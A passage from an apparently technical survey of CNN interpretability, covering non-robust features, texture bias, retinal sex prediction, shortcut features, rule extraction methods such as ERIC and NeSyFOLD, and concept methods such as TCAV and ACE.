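To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a network trained on it. For each training picture, they chose a new class, altered the pixels slightly until the network assigned the picture to that class, and gave it the new label. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet.

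| Training pictures | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row has the lowest scores but is the best evidence. Its labels were changed by a fixed rule, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animals would then call normal dogs cats and score close to zero. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned mostly from the alterations, and what it learned also applies to unaltered photographs.

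Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on features like these, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. An explanation method that adjusts its output to look sensible may be hiding features that affect the prediction. They think this problem has to be fixed during training, by building in human assumptions about which features count.

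### What the replies changed

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces the six comments and reports several successful replications and no failures. Two of the researchers who repeated the experiment, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first.

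Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the random-label result is weaker than it looks, because the alterations can carry faint traces of features that people do see. He trained a linear model on the random-label pictures using only ten robust features, and it classified 23.5% of normal CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The same procedure gave 6.8% with the fixed-rule pictures, below the 10% expected from guessing, so he found no such traces in them.

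Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built alterations that fool one particular network and hardly any other. They carried over to a newly trained network 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary alterations. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these alterations, the new network scored 2.8% on normal photographs. These adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network and contain nothing worth learning. In Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues' *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), the original team accepted this and said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes Nakkiran's kind, which it calls "adversarial bugs", from examples that do come from useful features.

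Nakkiran also thinks the definition is empty, and he has a point. If we add to "furriness" a quantity that is zero in every natural photograph but jumps after a tiny alteration, the sum counts as useful and non-robust, although only the furriness helps with prediction. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition includes such mixtures, but their experiment excludes them. If the alterations had changed only the added quantity, a network trained on the altered images would have learned nothing that applies to normal photographs.

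It is less clear how generally useful the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) calls the usefulness of such noise-like patterns suspicious, and argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. The replies also give only a partial description of the features. Goh tried to show what they might look like, but only for linear models. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer pointed to networks that learn from high-frequency components (very fine detail) alone, which indicates the scale of the patterns but not what they are.

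### Elephant skin on a cat

Texture is a milder case, because people have words for an elephant's wrinkled skin, though they may not use it to recognise an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They made 1,280 such images, including a cat with elephant skin, with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They used only source pictures that four standard CNNs classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons, and the four networks classified the same images.

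When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude the many answers that matched neither. The same architecture can learn to prefer shape. ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time after training on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet may prefer texture because it is enough to classify most of the images, since even BagNets, CNNs that see only small patches, do well on it.

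Later work found problems with the images used to support the standard claim that CNNs are biased towards texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that these images contain far more texture than shape, because the texture also fills the background. When the background was masked to white and then gradually restored, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that the "texture" included colour and parts of outlines, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

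Burgert and colleagues tested dependence on each cue by removing it and measuring how much accuracy remained, instead of putting cues in conflict. They cut pictures into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the squares to destroy the overall outline, or used a 6×6 grid to break up the parts as well. In other tests they smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, or removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

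| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (a vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training greatly reduces this dependence. Comparisons across a row are less reliable than they look, because the treatments differ in strength. By their measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so it is not surprising that the shuffle did more damage. Comparisons down a column are more reliable, and there the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy when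 the texture was smoothed, while people lost 2%.

So the 2018 figures probably exaggerate the role of texture, but the basic ResNet-50 still depends more than people do on detail within small regions. A user who hears that it recognised a cat "by its shape" will picture the outline of the whole animal, but the network uses something closer to contours a few dozen pixels across. The balance also varies with the subject. In the same study, networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

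### A patient's sex in the back of the eye

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a CNN that can predict a patient's sex from a fundus photograph, the picture of the retina that eye doctors routinely take. Until recently, nobody thought these photographs showed a patient's sex. The network was trained on photographs from 284,335 patients and had an AUC of 0.97 on two sets of new patients. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's, so guessing gives 0.5.

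Poplin and colleagues made heatmaps to see where the information lay, and eye doctors noted what each map highlighted without knowing which prediction it belonged to. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This narrows down the location but doesn't show what differs there. The maps are also only indirect evidence about the network that scored 0.97, because they came from separate, smaller networks.

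In a 2020 letter on *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Later studies have come close. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports an AUC of 0.93, and *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports AUCs from 0.93 to 0.95.

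One way to describe the signal in words is to measure features that doctors already have terms for, without using the network. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier study of young adults that did this. Women's retinas reflected more green and blue than men's, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the centre of vision. Together, such measurements predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.78. This is much better than guessing but well below the networks' performance, and it does not show that the networks use the same features.

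### Teaching people to see it

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a CNN on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. They then produced heatmaps, and they also altered photographs so that the network would score them as more "male" or more "female". The male versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc, while in the female versions the disc faded.

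They used these pictures as a source of guesses, not as explanations, and wrote down 14 measurable differences. Nine of the 14 held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up in another 400. Men's retinas had a greater total vessel length than women's, with more branches and more nodes (points where vessels fork or end). Vessels also covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

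These differences are real but small. The largest was 0.3 standard deviations, in the number of nodes. If the counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's eye would have more nodes than a randomly chosen woman's about 58% of the time.

Delavari and colleagues then taught the signs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Participants saw pairs of photographs and chose the man's. Before training, the doctors got 51.6% right and the laypeople 52.0%, neither distinguishable from guessing. Training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards the doctors scored 65.9% and the laypeople 66.2%, so years of looking at retinas made no difference. Delavari and colleagues compare this to an older finding about sexing day-old chicks, a notoriously difficult skill that novices learned quickly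 once someone explained what to look for.

The AUC measures how often a network chooses correctly from a pair, so its scores are roughly comparable with people's. The researchers' own network, trained on a small collection, had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets, and people ended up near 0.66. The best network, from Poplin and colleagues, scored 0.97, and people's improvement over guessing (0.5) was about a third as large. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) reports that Ipek Oruç, who led the research, thinks other differences remain to be discovered.

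Even that third may not be entirely due to the named signs. Every participant got both the descriptions and practice with feedback, so some may have picked up a cue that nobody has described. Delavari and colleagues showed that the five signs differ between men's and women's eyes, but they did not test whether the network's score changes when the signs do. The signs would describe the network faithfully only if its score changed with them.

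Newer work has not fully identified the features behind these predictions. In 2025 much the same team trained networks on retinal images from people with diabetic eye disease, and reported the results in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues). The heatmaps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, but the team says the specific features remain unclear. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* also calls the features behind the prediction elusive, even after heatmaps and measurements. Researchers can now name part of the signal in terms that a layperson can learn in a quarter of an hour, but the larger part remains unnamed.

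### Shortcuts

A *shortcut feature* predicts the label only because of how people collected the pictures. Suppose one hospital supplies 80% of the chest X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without, and stamps a small mark in the corner of each. A network that uses only the mark will be right 80% of the time on these X-rays but useless in a hospital that doesn't stamp them. Platzer's rain detector, which had learned to detect darkness, also used a shortcut. Engstrom and colleagues mention that a network might associate a green background with frogs and so call a horse on grass a frog.

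Shortcuts are hard to suspect but easy to put into words. If a network relies on the hospital's mark in an image, saying so is a complete explanation that any doctor can follow, and anyone can test it by covering the mark. With a non-robust feature, someone may know for certain that the network uses it and still be unable to describe it to the user.

The retinal signal for sex could be a shortcut, since nobody has named the feature behind it. Delavari and colleagues left diseased eyes out of their 2023 study because some diseases may be more common in one sex. Testing a network on photographs from elsewhere is more informative. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* was right on 86.5% of new photographs from the collection it had learned from, and on 78.6% of 252 photographs from an outside eye clinic. Most of that drop came from eyes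 with disease at the fovea, the centre of vision. The network was right on 85.4% of the clinic's healthy eyes, so its success probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the original collection.

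## Turning a network into logical rules

*Rule extraction* turns a trained network into logical rules, such as "If unit 96 is on and unit 12 is off, the picture shows a sandal." The logic of this rule is clear even if no one knows what either unit responds to. Rule extraction could therefore express a CNN's knowledge as logical rules first, and people could describe and name the features later.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) traces the idea to the late 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems out of units that each stood for a simple "and" condition. A later system, KBANN, started from human-written rules, refined them by training a network, and extracted the updated rules. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) counts 132 extraction methods.

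A *decompositional* method uses the network's weights or the activations of its units, and produces separate rules for separate parts of the network. A *pedagogical* method feeds inputs to the network and looks for rules that reproduce its outputs, without using the network's internals. This can work well for loan applications, where the inputs are things like income and age. But a CNN's inputs are pixels, and a rule about the brightness of a single pixel would mean nothing to users and would fail if the camera moved. Methods for CNNs therefore usually use the network's internals, though many borrow something from the pedagogical approach.

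The usual measure of success is *fidelity*, the share of pictures for which the rules and the network give the same answer. Fidelity is weaker than faithfulness, because rules can reproduce a network's answers without matching how it computes them.

### M-of-N rules

*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) describes units with M-of-N rules, which have the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". For example, 2-of-{A, B, not C} means "A and B, or A and not C, or B and not C". If all of a unit's weights were 1, −1 or 0 and its inputs were either on or off, the unit would be an M-of-N rule, so extracting a rule is a bit like rounding the weights.

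Their running example comes from a CNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. In the first layer, each channel has 28 × 28 = 784 positions, which they call neurons, and each neuron depends on a 5×5 patch of pixels. They choose one neuron to represent the channel and find a rule for it in four steps.

1. They turn the neuron's activation into a yes-or-no condition by choosing a threshold. The best threshold is the one with the highest *information gain*, meaning that knowing which side of it the neuron is on does most to reduce uncertainty about the network's answer.
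2. They choose a threshold for each of the 25 pixels in the same way, except that it now has to be informative about whether the neuron is on. If a pixel's weight is negative, they negate its condition.
3. They rank the 25 conditions by the size of their weights and try every M-of-N rule that uses the top N. That makes 325 rules. Allowing any selection of conditions would make about 419 million.
4. They score each rule for error and complexity and keep the best.

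Suppose the network labels 50 pictures as coats and 50 as sandals, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about a picture's label. If a threshold puts 40 coats and 10 sandals on one side, and 10 coats and 40 sandals on the other, the uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits, an information gain of 0.28. In the Fashion-MNIST network, neuron 96 had the highest gain of the 784 positions, but that gain was 0.015, so knowing its state alone removes almost none of the uncertainty about the label.

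### Weighing error against complexity

The error of a rule R is the share of test inputs on which it disagrees with the network about whether the neuron is on:

$$E(R)=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{x\in I}|R(x)-N(x)|$$

Here I is the set of test inputs. R(x) is 1 if the rule turns the neuron "on" for input x and 0 otherwise, and N(x) is defined the same way for the network.

The complexity of a rule depends on how many conditions someone would have to write down to spell it out using only "and" and "or". A 3-of-4 rule has four combinations of three conditions, which makes 12. A 5-of-13 rule has 1,287 combinations of five, which makes 6,435. Odense and d'Avila Garcez take the logarithm of this number and divide it by the logarithm for the longest possible rule. With n inputs available,

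$$C(R)=\frac{\log\left(M\binom{N}{M}\right)}{\log\left(K\binom{n}{K}\right)},\qquad K=\left\lceil\frac{n+1}{2}\right\rceil$$

For a 5×5 patch, n is 25 and K is 13, so the longest rule is 13-of-25, with 13 × 5,200,300 = 67,603,900 conditions. The two shorter rules score

$$\frac{\log 12}{\log 67{,}603{,}900}\approx 0.14\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\log 6{,}435}{\log 67{,}603{,}900}\approx 0.49$$

A 1-of-1 rule scores 0. The method then picks the rule with the lowest loss:

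$$L(R)=E(R)+\beta\,C(R)$$

The number β sets how much complexity counts relative to error. At β = 0, only error counts. At β = 0.1, replacing the 5-of-13 rule with the 3-of-4 rule reduces the complexity penalty by 0.1 × (0.49 − 0.14) = 0.035, so the change is worthwhile if it adds less than 3.5 percentage points of error.

Raising β changed the rule for neuron 96 from 5-of-13 to 3-of-4 and then to 1-of-1. The 3-of-4 rule made about 1.7 times as many errors as the 5-of-13 rule, and the 1-of-1 rule made about five times as many.

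The complexity score is only a rough guide to how hard a rule is to understand. A reader can understand "at least five of these 13 pixels are bright" without working through 1,287 separate combinations. The score also depends on how many inputs the rule leaves out. A 3-of-4 rule scores 0.14 when 25 inputs are available, but 0.03 when there are 128.

### Short rules for the last layer, but not for the others

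Odense and d'Avila Garcez applied the method to every layer of three small CNNs trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 8 filters, then a layer of 128 units and a final layer with one output per digit. The tests favoured the rules because each layer's rules received the network's true activations as input. In a complete chain of rules from pixels to answer, one layer's mistakes would carry over into the next.

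Even so, for many hidden layers they found no rules that were both short and accurate, and in some cases longer rules did not help either. The 128-unit layer was the hardest in the two networks trained in the ordinary way. It seems to have many inputs that individually matter too little to include in a rule but together change the result. One would expect this if the network uses distributed representations, as Smolensky's hypothesis 8b holds. Rules for the convolutional layers were simpler when the network used tanh, a function that levels off at both ends, than when it used ReLU, perhaps because levelling off leaves fewer inputs that matter slightly.

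The final layer was much easier to turn into rules. The next table gives the complexity and fidelity of its rules for three CNNs, including one that recognises people in the Olivetti collection of face photographs.

| Training pictures | Complexity ignored (β = 0) | Complexity penalised (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.70, fidelity 99.6% | 0.06, fidelity 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothes | 0.28, fidelity 99.3% | 0.06, fidelity 98.8% |
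| Olivetti faces | 0.03, fidelity 100% | 0.024, fidelity 99.9% |

With 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.06 is about that of a 3-of-9 rule, which is short enough to read. But the 98.7% accuracy is less impressive given that a rule that always answers "off" would match a digit's output unit 90% of the time if that unit is on for about a tenth of the pictures. And if ten rules each fail on 1.3% of pictures, up to 13% of pictures could have at least one rule wrong. In the third MNIST network, whose earlier layers had learned to compress and reconstruct pictures without labels, no final-layer rules were accurate at any complexity.

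These networks are tiny by current standards, and the search is heuristic. Ranking conditions by weight finds the best rule if the inputs can take every combination of values, but it may miss the best rule when inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared the heuristic with a slower algorithm, CORELS, on small networks that don't process images. CORELS found rules of similar complexity that were roughly one to three points more accurate, but it ran out of memory on a network with only 25 hidden units. The heuristic probably isn't the main reason for the failures in hidden layers, but nobody could run the same comparison on a large CNN.

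They also tested the rules on 1,000 adversarial examples made to fool the MNIST network. The network got every one wrong, while a version with its output layer replaced by rules got 376 right. They present this as a possible defence against such attacks. These were rules of maximum complexity, the most accurate kind on normal digits, yet they disagreed with the network on at least 376 of the pictures, so fidelity measured on ordinary pictures does not carry over to unusual ones.

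### Whole channels as atoms

Single pixels and positions are unsuitable for building rules about things in a picture, so later methods start at the last convolutional layer, where channels more often respond to objects and their parts. These methods treat each channel as an *atom*, a statement that is either true or false, and then replace everything above that layer with rules.

Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, call a channel "on" for a picture if its total activation is higher than its average over the training pictures. They train a decision tree to predict the CNN's answers from these on-or-off values. The tree tests one channel at a time, and each path from its root to an answer becomes a rule. The method uses the network's internal activations but learns the rules from its answers, so it is partly pedagogical.

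They tested it on VGG16, a CNN with 13 convolutional layers, which they trained on photographs of roads. For each of ten sets of three classes, the method produced 25 to 36 rules containing 127 to 197 conditions in total. On pictures held back from training, the rules were 0.1 to 21 percentage points less accurate than the CNN, and ten points less accurate on average. Allowing longer rules increased accuracy and fidelity. Extracting rules from several layers at once lowered accuracy, and the number of conditions grew exponentially with the number of layers.

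The best results were for distinguishing desert roads, forest roads and streets, with 25 rules that used 33 of the layer's 512 channels. One rule was "LW and not SG implies street". Townsend and colleagues looked at the pictures that most strongly activate the two channels and translated the rule as "if there is a crowd and no grass, it is a street". The network could use this rule because it only had to choose between three kinds of road, but it would be a bad rule for a person. Another rule classified a scene as a desert road if there was grass and no sign of trees. This rule explains why the network misclassified a forest road with a grassy verge and only a few trees as a desert road, as the rules also did.

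The number of atoms also depends on how the CNN was trained. If several channels respond to the same thing, the rules may have to include all of them. *Elite BackProp* (Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, 2021) adds a penalty during training that ties each class to a few "elite" channels and discourages responses to that class from the others. The paper compares the resulting rules with those from an ordinary CNN.

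| | Atoms | Rules | Fidelity | Accuracy of the CNN | Accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kinds of road, ordinary training | 44 | 56 | 82.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| 3 kinds of road, Elite BackProp | 12 | 36 | 89.9% | 89.5% | 84.5% |
| 6 kinds of animal, ordinary training | 54 | 63 | 57.7% | 86.5% | 57.2% |
| 6 kinds of animal, Elite BackProp | 26 | 32 | 72.7% | 89.2% | 71.5% |

Elite BackProp made the rules shorter and more accurate. But with six kinds of animal, the rules' answers still differed from the network's on more than a quarter of the pictures and were nearly 18 points less accurate.

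### More classes, worse rules

In *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) replace the decision tree with an algorithm that learns general rules and their exceptions, such as "it flies if it is a bird, unless it is a penguin". Stating rules this way takes fewer conditions than listing every case. They test the algorithm with and without Elite BackProp on indoor scenes and on 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

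Rule extraction loses the most information when it converts channel responses to "on" or "off". A CNN computes its class scores from how strongly each channel responds, but the rules only record whether the response is above a threshold. A response just above the threshold and one ten times as strong both become "on". In a follow-up, *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore train the channels to give nearly on-or-off responses. In the best version, they pick a few channels at random for each class before training starts. An added penalty pushes these channels towards 1 for pictures of their class and the rest towards 0, so rounding the values later changes little.

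The next table gives the fidelity of each method's rules and the total number of conditions they contain.

| Classes | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp | On-or-off training (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 89%, 52 | 93%, 28 | 93%, 12 | 98%, 5 |
| 3 kinds of room | 82%, 118 | 85%, 49 | 87%, 16 | 95%, 7 |
| 5 kinds of room | 65%, 171 | 67%, 131 | 70%, 30 | 75%, 8 |
| 10 kinds of room | 39%, 208 | 46%, 131 | 49%, 65 | 63%, 29 |
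| 43 traffic signs | 73%, 626 | 75%, 418 | 85%, 99 | 95%, 43 |

Fidelity rises across the columns while the rules get shorter. Longer rules usually have higher fidelity for a given network, as in the MNIST and road experiments, but changing how the network learns can both raise fidelity and shorten the rules. Fidelity drops steeply down the rows for rooms as classes are added. The traffic signs don't fit this pattern, probably because signs have standard designs with sharp edges, while a home office and a hotel room may contain much the same furniture.

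Across seven datasets, including two of road scenes, the rules from NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp were on average 12 points less accurate than the CNN. On-or-off training reduced the average gap to three points. This average understates the gap on datasets with more classes, because four of the datasets have only two or three classes, and on those the rules were slightly more accurate than the CNN. The rules were ten points less accurate than the CNN with five kinds of room, and eight points less accurate with ten kinds.

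On-or-off training also produces a new network designed for rules, so the rules don't describe the CNN that someone may already be using. The rules may also be circular. Each chosen channel learns to be on for pictures of its class and off for the others, so a rule like "it is a bathroom if channel 145 is on" may amount to "it is a bathroom if the bathroom detector is on". Padalkar and colleagues looked at one channel per class and found that the bathroom channel responded to toilets and sinks, and the bedroom channel to beds. This is reassuring, but they looked at only three pictures per channel.

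In one version of the experiment, the rules were accurate but had low fidelity, meaning they rarely agreed with the CNN. The CNN was trained only to make its channels on-or-off, not to classify, so it classified only 26% of pictures correctly. Rules built on its channels classified 79% correctly but agreed with the CNN on only 24%, so they were a decent classifier but did not explain the CNN's answers.

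*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still uses NeSyFOLD as its main example of extracting rules from CNNs, and warns that rule sets become much harder for people to understand as they gain conditions. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* applies the same rule-learning algorithm to a vision transformer and reports accuracy 5.14% better than the standard model's. Work that extracts rules from ordinary networks remains small in scale. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) tests networks with 32 to 128 hidden units, and its rules lose one to three points of accuracy. None of the CNN experiments above has more than 43 classes, whereas ImageNet has 1,000.

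*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* argues that training a network with continuous values and then approximating it with rules unavoidably leaves some gap between the network and the rules. It proposes networks whose units can be read as logical formulas, so that under certain conditions the network computes exactly what the formula expresses.

### Extracting a family tree of classes

Rules can also describe how a network relates its classes to one another, such as "every spaniel is a dog, and every dog is an animal". Training labels like "spaniel" and "tabby cat" don't include this information. In *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues tested whether CNNs learn it anyway, using networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

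The researchers measured how closely the activations of each pair of units rose and fell together over a set of test pictures, and linked pairs with a correlation above 0.3. They used these links to calculate a position for each class's output unit, then built a tree by repeatedly merging the closest groups of classes. They matched groups in the tree to categories in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific. For example, a group of ten classes that included eight of twelve dog breeds would match "dog" with a score of 2 × 8 / (10 + 12) = 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match.

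Classes that are close in WordNet also tended to be close in the networks, and the extracted trees matched the WordNet hierarchy reasonably well. CNNs with extra branches trained on the broader categories matched it better than ordinary CNNs.

This family tree of classes is one of the few kinds of symbolic description that researchers have extracted from CNNs trained on all of ImageNet. But its words come from WordNet, and the method deletes any group that matches no WordNet category. If a network had grouped mops with animals that have corded white coats, the tree would not include that group. The tree also doesn't explain why the network put a particular picture in a particular class.

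### Symbols that don't yet refer to anything

Ciatto and colleagues use a definition of symbolic representation that requires a set of symbols, rules of grammar for combining them, and a meaning for every symbol and permitted combination. They point out that distributed representations fail the last requirement because each number in them means almost nothing without the others. Rule extraction supplies the symbols and the grammar but not the meanings, since an atom such as "filter 96 is on" refers only to a number inside the network.

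In an example from Padalkar and colleagues, the raw output of NeSyFOLD might be "the picture belongs to class 2 if filter 3 is off, filter 54 is on and exception 1 does not apply". After labelling, the same rule could read "it is a bathroom if there is no bed, there is a bathtub and exception 1 does not apply". The logic and fidelity are identical, but a user can check only the labelled rule against the picture. The labels also have to be right, and Townsend and colleagues couldn't always find a suitable one. They called one channel "Grey" because they had no better label. Another, which they labelled "TreesMisc", responded to forest scenes with something in the middle, such as cars, a lake or planks of wood. A reader learns very little from a rule containing "not TreesMisc", even though it looks like an explanation.

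Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022) produced some of the shortest rules in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used ERIC and Elite BackProp on two-class tasks and allowed at most three conditions per rule, which limits a decision tree to eight rules.

| Task | Accuracy of the CNN | Accuracy of the rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female face | 93.0% | 87.3% | 91.1% |
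| Healthy chest X-ray or fluid around the lungs | 95.4% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| Healthy chest X-ray or COVID-19 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The COVID-19 rules lose no accuracy and agree with the network on almost every picture, which is close to ideal on both measures. One rule classifies an X-ray as COVID-19 if NY is on and both MC and ET are off. To find out what these symbols stood for, Ngan and colleagues examined where in the picture each channel responds and which X-rays activate it most and least. NY and ET responded to haziness in different parts of the lungs, which makes medical sense. MC responded to the overall greyness of the image. The COVID-19 X-rays came from one collection and the healthy ones from another, so greyness may have indicated only where a picture came from.

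The rules reproduced this shortcut accurately, so their high fidelity did not reveal it. MC was also not an obvious channel to examine. Ngan and colleagues had grouped the channels by the part of the chest they respond to, and had labelled MC's group "redundant" because its channels matched no clear region. That group contained 66% of the channels in the networks trained to detect fluid around the lungs.

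## Finding concepts inside the network and naming them

Ngan and colleagues looked at pictures to work out what the channels in their rules stood for, but other methods automate parts of this work. Some start from a word and look for a matching pattern in the network's activations, while others start from the activations and look for patterns that people might recognise. The pattern is often a direction across many channels, so no single channel needs to have a clear meaning.

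A name found in this way can mislead if it fits only the pictures that activate the pattern most strongly, or if it fits well but describes something that hardly affects the prediction.

### Testing a concept that already has a name

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method for testing whether a CNN uses a concept such as stripes to recognise zebras. The user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The *concept activation vector* is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough.

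The next step is to calculate whether moving a picture's activations slightly in that direction would raise the zebra score. If $h_k$ is the score for class k as a function of the layer's activations $f(x)$, and $v$ is the concept vector with its length set to 1, the sensitivity for picture x is the directional derivative

$$S(x)=\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of pictures of the class for which this number is positive.

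For example, a layer might have only two channels and a "striped" vector of (0.6, 0.8). The gradient shows how fast the zebra score rises with each channel.

| Zebra picture | Gradient | Sensitivity to "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 |
| D | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. Pictures A and B count equally, although the effect is ten times as large in A. A concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture would score 1, higher than one with a large effect on three quarters of them. The score is even cruder at the top of many CNNs, where the class score is a weighted sum of channel averages. There the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every picture, so a concept vector can only score 0 or 1.

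The derivative also describes a hypothetical change. A zebra picture with hidden stripes can still have a high sensitivity to "striped", because adding stripes would raise its score.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines and, more troublingly, "female" for aprons.

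"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" checked TCAV against a known answer by training networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. In some training sets the captions were often wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed how much each one had depended on the text. All the networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched both results.

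The vector's meaning depends on the example pictures. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, evidently because the example photographs contained suits. A high score for "CEO" could therefore mean that the network responds to suits, and the user would have to inspect the examples to find out.

### Concepts that nobody asked about

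TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed this limit with a method called ACE. It cuts 50 pictures of a class into segments at three levels of detail, enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture, and runs it through the network. It then groups segments with similar activations, discards those that fit no group well, and calculates a TCAV score for each remaining group, though people still have to name the groups.

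ACE's groups looked coherent. About 30 participants tried to find the odd one out among six images, and they were right 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% of the time with hand-labelled groups. Naming the groups was harder. When participants described a group in one word, 56% on average gave the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Using "person" as an atom would produce a different rule from using "face".

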